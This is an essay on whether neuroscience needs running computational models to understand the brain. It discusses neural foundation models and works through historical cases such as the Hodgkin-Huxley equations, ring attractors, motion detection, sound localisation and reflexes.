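The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* (2026) has answers to the first and the last. A foundation model is a large network that researchers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to the essay, such models can learn from many brains together because activity in those brains has a common structure. For example, when monkeys compare two successive stimuli, all the neurons in the prefrontal cortex take part in two sets of collective patterns, one for what each stimulus was and one for when it came, rather than forming a separate group for each kind of information. Experimenters can recover such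 patterns from different samples of neurons, and the patterns are similar in different animals doing the same thing.

The essay also anticipates two problems. What a set of neurons does for an animal depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps a lifetime of experience, and there may never be enough recordings to cover all of that. A model that did cover it might be as useless as the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is as large as the empire it depicts.

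### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

Serre and Pavlick discuss the best-known foundation model of neural activity, a model of mouse visual cortex that Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published in 2025. Wang's team recorded about 900 minutes of activity from eight mice watching video clips, including scenes from action films, and trained a network to predict each neuron's response from the video. One part of the network corrects for where the mouse is looking, and another accounts for whether it is running and how wide its pupils are. A shared core extracts features from the video, and a separate set of weights for each neuron turns these features into a predicted response.

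To model a new mouse, the team kept the core and fitted only the other parts, which takes far less data than starting again. The model also predicted responses well to stimuli quite unlike its training videos, such as moving noise patterns and flashing dots. These stimuli are a much harder test than more clips of the same kind, because a model that had only learned the regularities of films would probably fail on them.

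An experimenter can show a living mouse only so many videos, but can run any number through the model. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* adds that hundreds of laboratories could study identical copies with complete control. The MICrONS researchers used a model of this kind to find that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. The model let them separate what a neuron responds to from where in the scene it responds. Once they had allowed for how close the neurons' fibres run, only similarity in what the neurons respond to helped predict which ones connect. This discovery about the brain would have been very hard to make from the raw recordings.

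It is also a descriptive discovery, since it shows which neurons connect but not what the connections accomplish. Serre and Pavlick similarly say that the information on cell types and anatomy in the 2025 model falls short of revealing how the cortex computes. The model was built to study the brain, but researchers now have to study the model itself with the methods they use on brains. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) have begun to do this in *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?* They present simple stimuli, record how each artificial neuron's response changes over time, and analyse how the whole population represents the stimuli.

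### Equally good predictions from different models

Models can predict the same recordings equally well and still fit different accounts of how the brain works. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans of people looking at pictures. One network had a single chain of layers for all the areas from V1 to V4, and another had a separate branch for each area. Both predicted the scans accurately, but only the network with the single chain developed a sequence of stages from simple features to complex ones. Networks trained to recognise objects also have such a sequence, and many researchers had taken their success at predicting brain activity as evidence that the brain must have one too. The brain may well have one, but a network can predict these scans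 accurately without it.

Tatiana Engel, a computational neuroscientist then at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, encountered the problem while studying decisions. When an animal decides whether dots are moving left or right, for example, the average firing rate of certain neurons climbs steadily. The standard explanation is that these neurons gradually accumulate evidence. But suppose a neuron jumps from 10 spikes a second to 50 in each of four trials, after 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds respectively. The average over the four trials goes from 10 to 20, 30, 40 and finally 50, so it appears to climb gradually even though the neuron jumped every time. In 2015 one group concluded that jumps fit single-trial data better than gradual increases do, and researchers have debated this since.

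Engel wanted to test more than two possibilities, so she used flexible models that can take on almost any dynamics. She and Mikhail Genkin first tried them on artificial data whose true dynamics they knew. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) reports that some of the models that best predicted new data were among the furthest from the true dynamics. Many models predicted about equally well and had features that the true dynamics lacked.

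Genkin and Engel stopped choosing models by prediction alone. They fitted models to two different samples of data from the same system, expecting the true features to appear in both models and features that came from noise to differ. By keeping only the shared features, they recovered the correct model of the artificial data. With real recordings, different samples also led to similar models. A mistaken assumption in the method would affect both samples in the same way, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a model is correct. But the comparison removes one common source of error, and researchers can use it without knowing the correct model beforehand.

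### Orbits without a law of gravity

Noise was part of the problem in Engel's case. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a network can miss the underlying law even when the data are clean and the law is simple. They simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's law of gravitation:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

*F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The researchers trained a network on the positions of the planets over time, and it learned to predict future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The forces made no sense, and the law they implied depended on which solar systems the researchers examined.

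It may seem odd that anything could predict orbits without knowing about gravity, but for some orbits it is easy. Suppose a planet moves in a circle at constant speed and advances by an angle θ at each time step. With positions measured from the star, the following rule is always exactly right:

next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position

If θ is 60 degrees, 2 cos θ is 1, so the next position is the current one minus the previous one. A planet that has moved from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87) will go next to (−0.5, 0.87). A forecaster could estimate θ for each planet from its past positions and predict its future positions indefinitely. The rule contains no masses and no force, and it cannot be used to explain why the outer planets take longer to go round or to predict what would happen if the star became heavier. Vafa's network seems to have learned many such rules of thumb,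 probably much more complicated ones.

The experiment is strong evidence that training a network to predict does not automatically make it learn the principle behind the data. The test was favourable to the network in one respect, because the data followed a principle that fits on one line, and the visual cortex may not follow one that short. But the training did not reward the network for learning a law that applied everywhere, though a different kind of training might reward that.

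### Compression, and looking inside the model

Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, takes the orbit experiment as a warning to neuroscience. In this essay for The Transmitter, he argues that understanding requires compression into a short description:

1. People understand something when they can simulate it in their heads.
2. Only a compressed theory is small enough for that. Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the nerve impulse, for instance, has four variables.
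3. Compressed theories also carry over to new subjects. Newton's law covers falling apples and tides as well as planets, and Hubel and Wiesel's work on V1 inspired the convolutional networks that engineers now use.
4. Large predictive models do not need to compress so much, so they can be accurate without offering either benefit.

Zador observes that Newton's theory was hardly more accurate than the old system, in which astronomers added circles upon circles to match the planets' paths. The theory's advantage was that it replaced all the circles with one law.

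The first two steps persuasively describe what people usually mean by understanding. The third is weaker, because the mouse model generalised to new kinds of stimulus and to new mice without anyone extracting a short theory from it. The gap between films and flashing dots is much smaller than that between planets and tides, but the result still shows that compression is not the only way to generalise. Zador also cannot guarantee that the brain's workings can be compressed, and Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with Go suggests that some of what the brain does may have no short description.

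Serre and Pavlick accept that prediction is not explanation, and propose to find explanations by studying how trained predictive models work. In The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), Pavlick says that AI systems act so much like people that we ought to be able to learn something from them about how people do the same things. Researchers already have methods for tracing computations inside artificial networks, and Serre and Pavlick think the findings can become hypotheses about brains.

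The main example comes from language models. Researchers can add a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity for the word "good" and get "bad". A different pattern gives "bueno", the Spanish translation. The same patterns work for other words, so the model seems to represent a relation such as "opposite of" as a constant shift. If human brains do this too, the difference between a person's brain activity for "good" and for "bad" should resemble the difference for other pairs of opposites. Neuroscientists can test this with scanners or electrodes, and the idea is simple enough for people to reason about.

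The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026) recommends that researchers who find a mechanism in a model then alter it to see which of the model's similarities to the brain depend on it. This could show why a model has a high score, which the score alone doesn't explain.

A network may use a mechanism that brains do not. Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, sometimes did well even when critics withheld the description of the task, apparently by exploiting regularities in the sequence of choices. Researchers who dissect it might therefore learn very little about people. Serre and Pavlick reply that even a wrong mechanism can suggest a useful experiment, which is fair as long as someone does the experiment on a brain. They also suggest building in constraints like those of evolution and development, so that a model is more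 likely to arrive at the brain's solution.

### When prediction may be enough

Some purposes may not require an explanation. Serre and Pavlick list several for which accurate prediction matters most, including adapting brain stimulation to a Parkinson's patient from moment to moment, detecting early signs of depression, and restoring walking after a spinal injury with implants. *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that a model could indicate which neurons to stimulate to move a brain out of a diseased state, even if no one can explain why it works.

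Zador states the case for this view more bluntly than its supporters do, although he does not ultimately accept it. The United States spends about 250 times as much on its two main science agencies as on its arts endowment, and he doubts that this is because the public finds understanding beautiful. He thinks most people would be content without the theory if predictions led to drugs and ways of suppressing seizures.

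This seems right for a device that someone can test and correct. A patient whose implant stops her seizures is not worse off because her doctors cannot explain the model inside it. But a treatment changes the brain, and as Gregory said of the radio with a missing part, the result is a different system. A model trained only on recordings from untreated brains may predict it badly. Adding recordings made during stimulation may make the model reliable for that kind of stimulation, but researchers cannot yet record the effects of a drug that nobody has made, or effects that take twenty years to appear. To predict those, they need to know which of the model's regularities will still hold after treatment, and they cannot learn this from how accurately the model predicts the brain as it is now.

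## Brain functions that are now well understood, and how that happened

Neuroscientists can explain some functions of the nervous system step by step and predict what will happen when conditions change. The history of these explanations is evidence on whether understanding requires a running computational model. That claim looks strong if every explanation came only after someone had built such a model, but it needs qualifying if a description and a diagram were enough for some of them.

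### The nerve impulse

During a nerve impulse, the voltage across a neuron's membrane briefly reverses, and the reversal travels along the neuron's fibre. In 1939 Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis observed that the membrane of the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick, conducts electricity much better while an impulse passes. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* recounts that they did not identify what caused this change.

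In the summer of 1949, Hodgkin and Huxley used an electronic circuit called a voltage clamp to hold the nerve membrane at a fixed voltage while they measured the current crossing it. After a sudden step in voltage, current flowed briefly inward and then outward. When they replaced the sodium in the surrounding water with choline, which cannot cross the membrane, the inward current disappeared, so sodium ions must have carried it. Potassium ions carried the outward current. The experiments took about a month, according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025). Hodgkin thought they went so quickly because "we had spent so long thinking and making calculations" about what sort of system could produce an impulse. Rough calculations therefore guided the measurements, and the full model came afterwards.

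Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, gave this equation for the current through a patch of membrane:

I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴(V − VK) + gNa m³h(V − VNa) + gL(V − VL)

I is the total current, and V is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value. The term C dV/dt is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge because it is a thin insulator between two conductors. The next term is the potassium current, where gK is the conductance (how easily ions cross) when every route for potassium is open, n⁴ is the fraction of that conductance in use, and VK is the voltage at which there is no net flow of potassium. In the sodium term, m³ describes how far the routes for sodium have opened. These routes shut again even if the voltage stays constant, so the term also includes h, which describes how far they remain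 unblocked. The last term is a small leak current carried by other ions.

The quantity n changes according to its own equation, and m and h have similar ones:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

The rates α and β depend only on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested picturing four particles that must all be in position before potassium can cross, with n as the chance that any one of them is there. This explains why the recorded potassium conductance starts to rise slowly but starts to fall at once. The chance that all four are in position, n⁴, rises only to 0.0001 when n goes from 0 to 0.1, but falls to 0.66 when n drops from 1 to 0.9.

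All the numbers in the equations came from experiments with the voltage held still. Hodgkin and Huxley then tested the equations by letting the voltage vary and checking whether an impulse appeared. Huxley worked through the calculations in tiny steps on a hand-cranked calculator. To find the speed of an impulse along a fibre, they had to guess a speed and follow the voltage. If the guess was wrong, the voltage headed towards infinity. It returned to rest only if the speed was right. The equations gave a speed of 18.8 metres a second, compared with 21.2 in the fibre they were modelling. They also gave roughly the right shape for the impulse, the right threshold for starting one, and the short period afterwards when the fibre cannot fire again. They also reproduced an effect in which a fibre fires when a current that has been holding it below threshold stops. However, the model exchanged too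 much potassium with its surroundings, which Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain.

Before anyone had identified ion channels, the proteins through which the ions pass, they also inferred that something in the membrane must move as though it carried about six charges. Near the resting voltage, the sodium conductance grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) for every 4 millivolts, whereas a particle with a single electronic charge would need about 25 millivolts to produce that change. The moving charge would itself be a current. They had not detected it, so they reasoned that it could be at most a few per cent of the sodium current. Catacuzzeno and colleagues report that other researchers recorded it some 20 years later, at about 2 per cent.

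This remarkable prediction came from the steepness of a measured curve and a standard law of physics, and did not require a running model. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was no evidence for the particles they had in mind, because quite different equations would probably have worked as well. They chose the fourth power in n⁴ partly for convenience, and thought a fifth or sixth might have fitted better, so the later discovery that potassium channels have four matching parts is less support for n⁴ than it seems.

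Running the model also showed that the changes Hodgkin and Huxley had measured are enough to produce an impulse. Knowing that sodium rushes in and potassium then flows out isn't enough to predict whether the result will be a full impulse, a small bump or an endless oscillation, because the voltage alters the conductances, which in turn alter the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that they could not usually tell in advance how changing one of the equations would affect the result. Of all the cases in this history, theirs best supports the view that a running model is necessary.

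### The sense of direction

In 1984 James Ranck reported cells in the rat's brain that each fire when the head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. These head direction cells keep their preferred directions for some time in the dark, although these slowly drift. If one cell's preferred direction shifts, the others shift by the same amount. Both findings indicate that the cells do more than respond to landmarks.

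In the mid-1990s, Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues offered an explanation in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, refining an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers. They imagined the head direction cells arranged in a ring, in order of preferred direction. Cells near each other on the ring excite each other, and cells far apart inhibit each other. The only stable pattern of activity is then a single cluster of active cells, which later researchers call a bump, and its position on the ring represents the animal's heading. Theorists call such a network a ring attractor.

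Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use an equation of this kind:

τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σ (Wⱼₖ + v Uⱼₖ) φ(hₖ) + c

Here hⱼ is the input to cell *j*, and φ(h) is the cell's activity, which equals h when h is positive and is zero otherwise. N is the number of cells, c is a constant input to all of them, and v is how fast the animal is turning. The sum runs over every cell *k*. W is the connection that holds the bump in place and U the one that moves it:

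Wⱼₖ = A + B cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

Uⱼₖ = sin(θⱼ − θₖ)

Each θ is a cell's preferred direction. Suppose there are six cells, for 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, with A = −1, B = 4 and c = 2. Each cell then has a connection of strength 3 to itself, 1 to each neighbour, −3 to each cell two places away and −5 to the cell opposite.

Suppose the animal faces 0°, so the 0° cell has an activity of 6 and the cells for 60° and 300° have 3 each. The input to the 0° cell is (3 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 3)/6 + 2 = 6, so it stays at 6. The 60° cell receives (1 × 6 + 3 × 3 − 3 × 3)/6 + 2 = 3, so it stays at 3. The 120° cell receives −3 and remains silent. The bump therefore persists without any signal from the eyes.

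If the animal turns right, the U connections add a little to the 60° cell's activity and subtract a little from the 300° cell's. Once these reach 4 and 2, the bump points about 11° to the right. When the turn stops, v returns to zero and the new pattern sustains itself, as the old one did. In the version by Skaggs and colleagues, separate "rotation cells" move the bump. Each one fires only when the bump is at its place on the ring and the balance organs in the ear signal a turn. It then excites the head direction cells a little further round in the direction of the turn.

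Skaggs and colleagues said that the ring in their drawing did not reflect where the cells lie in a rat's brain, but in a fly the cells do lie in a ring. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman reported imaging this ring-shaped structure in the brains of flies walking on a ball. A single bump of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned. When the fly could see two identical stripes, there was still only one bump, which occasionally jumped from one alignment with the stripes to another. In darkness the bump followed the fly's turns, with growing error, and while the fly stood still the encoded heading sometimes persisted for more than 30 seconds. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, list several of these observations as signatures of a ring attractor.

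Researchers then worked out the wiring. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a loop in which neurons carrying turning signals move the bump. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* later traced the connections between neurons at the core of the circuit. Two groups of neurons, one for each direction of turn, receive signals from the compass neurons and send signals back to compass neurons one step further around the ring. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) concludes that the fly has the double-ring design that theorists had proposed for this job.

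Theorists had wrongly assumed that a ring attractor needs many neurons, because a small one should hold only a few fixed headings. The fly has few such neurons, yet Noorman and colleagues found no sign that its bump tends to settle at particular positions. They proved that even a tiny network, such as the six-cell one above, can hold every heading if its connections have exactly the right strengths. But if all the connections in the six-cell network are 1 per cent too weak, the difference between the 60° and 300° cells shrinks by about 1 per cent in every interval τ, and the heading drifts back to 0°.

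Recent work suggests this sensitivity is a serious problem. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained networks on compass wiring from four flies. The networks held a heading to within about 1.6°, but changing every weight by 1 per cent raised the error to between 10° and 28°. A living fly's synapses surely vary by more than that, so either something keeps correcting them or the real circuit is more robust than these models. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) compared real compass wiring with shuffled versions under many plausible values for the properties a wiring map leaves out. The real wiring tracked turns better under nearly half of those values and worse under less than a tenth, which is only moderate evidence that the exact wiring matters.

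Different circuits can also form such a ring. Pisokas (2021), in *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, points out that seeing a bump does not reveal the circuit that produces it. When he redrew the fly's connections as a diagram, he found an eightfold ring in which each inhibitory neuron inhibits all the others, whereas in the classic models inhibition acts mainly on the far side of the ring. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, found that the locust's circuit has a different pattern of inhibition from the fly's. In their simulations, both circuits worked as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster and the locust's tolerated more noise.

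Without the model, researchers would still have seen a bump of activity moving around a ring, and would probably have guessed that it was a compass. It would have been much harder to explain why the bump outlasts the signals that created it, or what the offset connections are for. Skaggs and colleagues explained the main idea in words, and a reader can check it on paper with six cells. Researchers needed mathematics and simulation to work out how precisely a real circuit must set its connections.

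### Detecting motion

Bernhard Hassenstein, a biologist, and Werner Reichardt, a physicist, worked out a theory of motion detection without recording from a single neuron. They held a beetle by its back so that it gripped a light globe made of forking paths, which turned beneath it as it walked. At every fork the beetle had to go left or right. When the surrounding stripes moved, it tended to turn with them, and the two researchers measured how its choices depended on what it had seen. In 1956 they proposed that the beetle's visual system compares two neighbouring points, A and B, as follows:

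R(t) = A(t − d) × B(t) − A(t) × B(t − d)

A(t) and B(t) are the changes in brightness at the two points, and d is a delay. A positive R means motion from A to B, and a negative R means the reverse.

Suppose d is 20 milliseconds and a bright spot, with a value of 1, passes A at time 0 and B at 20 milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds, the delayed signal from A and the current signal from B are both 1, so the first product is 1. The second product is 0, because the spot has left A and was not at B earlier. R is therefore 1. If the spot passes B first and A 20 milliseconds later, the products are 0 and 1, and R is −1. If both points brighten together, the products are equal and R is 0, so a flash of light produces no motion signal.

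The formula makes predictions that would be hard to guess from watching beetles. If the spot is bright at A but dark at B (a value of −1), R is −1 and the spot should seem to move backwards. Beetles did turn the wrong way when the brightness changed like this. The formula also predicts that the response to moving stripes depends on how many pass each second rather than on their speed, and experiments on flies confirmed this.

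Physiologists did not find the cells that first signal the direction of motion in flies until more than half a century later. These cells, called T4 and T5, compare neighbouring points at different times, as the formula requires. But T4 responds to moving light edges and T5 to dark ones, whereas the formula handles both with the same multiplication. The subtraction takes place in cells further along the pathway. T4 and T5 cells tuned to one direction excite them, and those tuned to the opposite direction indirectly inhibit them.

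In 2016 Juergen Haag, Alexander Borst and colleagues found that T4 compares three points rather than two, boosting its response to motion in one direction and suppressing it in the other. Horace Barlow and William Levick had proposed this kind of suppression for the rabbit's retina in 1965. Researchers have since disagreed about whether T4 multiplies. Recordings in 2018 suggested that quick excitation and slower inhibition are enough without multiplication, while a 2022 study described how the cell could multiply by combining excitation with a release from inhibition. A trained simulation of the fly by Lappalainen and colleagues matched the 2018 account more closely.

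The correlator was therefore broadly right about what the circuit computes but only partly right about how. Without it, the early experiments would have produced only a list of stimuli and the turns they evoked, and physiologists would have had less reason to look for a delay and an asymmetry. It is a model in the sense relevant here, though it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Locating a sound

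A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left, by up to about 0.7 milliseconds in people. In 1948 the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could read this difference. Fibres from the two ears run towards each other past a row of cells, and each cell fires most when signals from both sides arrive together. A cell therefore responds best when

tL + dL = tR + dR

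where tL and tR are the times at which the sound reaches each ear, and dL and dR are the times the signals then take along the fibres. Suppose the row has five cells. The delay from the left ear is 0.1 milliseconds for the first, 0.2 for the second and so on up to 0.5, and the delays from the right ear run the other way, from 0.5 down to 0.1. A sound reaches the right ear 0.2 milliseconds early. Signals coincide at the second cell, where the left one arrives after 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 milliseconds and the right one after 0 + 0.4. If the sound comes from straight ahead, they coincide at the middle cell. The position of the most active cell thus indicates the direction of the sound.

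Forty years later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found something very like this in the barn owl, which can catch mice in complete darkness. Fibres from the two ears enter a structure in the brainstem from opposite sides, and the delays along them change steadily with depth. In 1989, engineers built a silicon chip that could locate sounds using the same principle.

Mammals also have cells that compare the timing at the two ears, but experiments suggest that precisely timed inhibition, rather than the length of the fibres in a delay line, sets the time difference each cell prefers. In 2001 David McAlpine and colleagues reported that many such neurons in guinea pigs respond best to time differences larger than the animal's head can produce. Those cells would be nearly useless in Jeffress's scheme. The next year, a team that included McAlpine and Benedikt Grothe blocked inhibition in the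 gerbil's brainstem with a drug, and the cells' preferred time difference moved towards zero.

The rival theory is that mammals compare the total activity of two large groups of cells, one on each side of the brain. A sound from straight ahead might drive both groups at 50, and one from the right might drive the left group at 70 and the right group at 30, so no cell has to represent a particular direction. The dispute continues because recordings and anatomy in cats gave some support to delay lines, and later experiments cast doubt on how much the inhibition matters. Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated in 2004 that the best arrangement depends on the size of the head and the pitch of the sound, so different arrangements may suit owls and gerbils.

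Jeffress's model is simple, and a machine built on it can locate sounds, but it may be wrong about every mammal. Only recordings from neurons could reveal this. In the owl, however, the model explains why the fibres run as they do, which someone might not have worked out from the anatomy alone.

### Simple cells and a simple reflex

Hubel and Wiesel made their main discovery by accident. In 1958 they were projecting spots for a cat to see, and a neuron in its visual cortex barely responded until they pushed a glass slide into the projector, when it fired rapidly. The edge of the slide had cast a faint moving line at the angle the neuron responded to most strongly. No theory had predicted this, so it is one of the best examples of description coming before theory.

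Hubel and Wiesel used a drawing to explain how a cortical cell could prefer bars at one angle. Suppose the cell receives signals from four cells whose small patches of the scene lie one above another, and fires when its input reaches 3. A vertical bar covers all four patches and supplies 4, so the cell fires, but a horizontal bar covers only one patch and supplies 1, which is too little. They called cells of this kind simple cells, and proposed that complex cells, which respond to a bar anywhere within a larger area, combine signals from several simple cells. Experiments in the 1990s supported the basic scheme for simple cells. Incoming fibres tended to connect to simple cells whose preferred line ran through the fibre's own patch, and much of the preference for angle remained when researchers cooled the cortex to silence its own circuits.

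The drawing explains why a simple cell prefers one angle, but it gives the wrong result when the bar is stronger. If the horizontal bar is four times as strong, the one patch it covers supplies 4 and the cell should fire. But real simple cells keep their preference for angle whether a bar is faint or bright. Adding up the inputs also can't explain why a crossing bar weakens a cell's response, the puzzle that led Heeger to his formula.

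Two German doctors independently described the knee-jerk reflex in 1875, and one of them, Carl Westphal, doubted that it was a reflex at all. He thought the muscle might be responding directly to the tap. In the 1890s Charles Sherrington cut nerve roots in animals and showed that the response depends on a path into the spinal cord and out again. He also found that the opposing muscle relaxes during the reflex. In the 1940s David Lloyd measured how long signals of this kind spend in the cord, and found that the fastest pass through too quickly to cross more than one synapse.

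These facts are enough to draw the whole circuit and explain, without an equation, why the leg kicks, why it stops kicking if disease destroys the sensory fibres, and why the other muscle does not resist. But after some injuries to the brain or spinal cord, a stretched muscle jerks repeatedly, a condition called clonus. The usual explanation is that the reflex is a loop, since each contraction changes the stretch that caused it. The circuit diagram does not show whether the movement will die away or grow, because that depends on the strength of the reflex. If each response is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction, an initial stretch of 10 leads to −5, 2.5 and −1.25, and the movement dies away. If injury strengthens the reflex so that each response is 1.2 times the last, the sequence is 10, −12, 14.4, and the jerking grows until the muscle can pull no harder.

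### Whether a diagram counts as a model

| Function | What came first | Main explanation | What would be missing without it | How it fared later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve impulse | Measurements guided by rough calculations | Equations solved step by step | Proof that the measured changes are enough to produce an impulse | Ion channels fit the general picture, though the equations did not establish it |
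| Sense of direction | Recordings from rats | A ring of cells, in words and then equations | Why a heading persists and how turning moves it | Closely matched in the fly, except for the number of cells |
| Motion detection | Experiments on behaviour | A formula simple enough to work by hand | A reason to look for a delay and a comparison | Right in outline, corrected in detail |
| Locating a sound | The idea, long before the relevant recordings | A diagram of delay lines | What the layout of the owl's fibres is for | Supported in the owl, disputed in mammals |
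| Simple cells | An accidental recording | A diagram of inputs in a row | Why a cell prefers one angle | Supported, but incomplete |
| Knee-jerk reflex | Clinical observation | A diagram of a few neurons | Why the leg kicks | Still accepted, with arithmetic needed for clonus |

Every row contains a model if any account of how the parts produce a result counts as one. Hubel and Wiesel's drawing would qualify, and so would a sketch of the knee-jerk reflex. Someone who thinks models are necessary can defend the claim this way, but the definition makes it trivial, because a sentence or a sketch would be enough and nobody would have to build anything. "Understanding requires a model" would then mean only that a map is not enough, which most advocates of mapping already accept.

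The claim that understanding requires a computational model is worth arguing about only if the model has to be run. The reflex and the simple cell are then counterexamples, at least for the main facts about them. Jeffress's delay lines and the motion correlator come close, because a reader can follow them with a pencil. The nerve impulse does need a running model, and so does the ring of head direction cells when the question is how accurately it can hold a heading. In both, the parts affect one another, whereas signals travel one way in Jeffress's diagram and in Hubel and Wiesel's. The reflex likewise called for arithmetic only when doctors had to treat it as a loop. Bechtel and Abrahamsen made this argument about the body's daily clock, and these cases support it. Most of the cortex is full of loops, so running models are probably needed more there than for a reflex.

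Descriptive work mattered more in these histories than the table suggests. Ranck's recordings revealed the head direction cells that later work set out to explain, and Hodgkin and Huxley needed voltage clamp measurements to build their equations. Wiring maps have mostly come later. According to *Connectomes*, maps of the fly's nonvisual sensory circuits have more often completed and confirmed existing ideas than produced unexpected ones. That may be because researchers have mapped the circuits they already had ideas about.

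All six functions are also unusually favourable cases. Most lie close to a sense organ or a muscle, and researchers could say fairly exactly what the cells achieve in each. Researchers have no comparably good explanation of how the brain recognises a face or plans a journey, with or without a computational model, so these six successes cannot show which approach will work for such functions.
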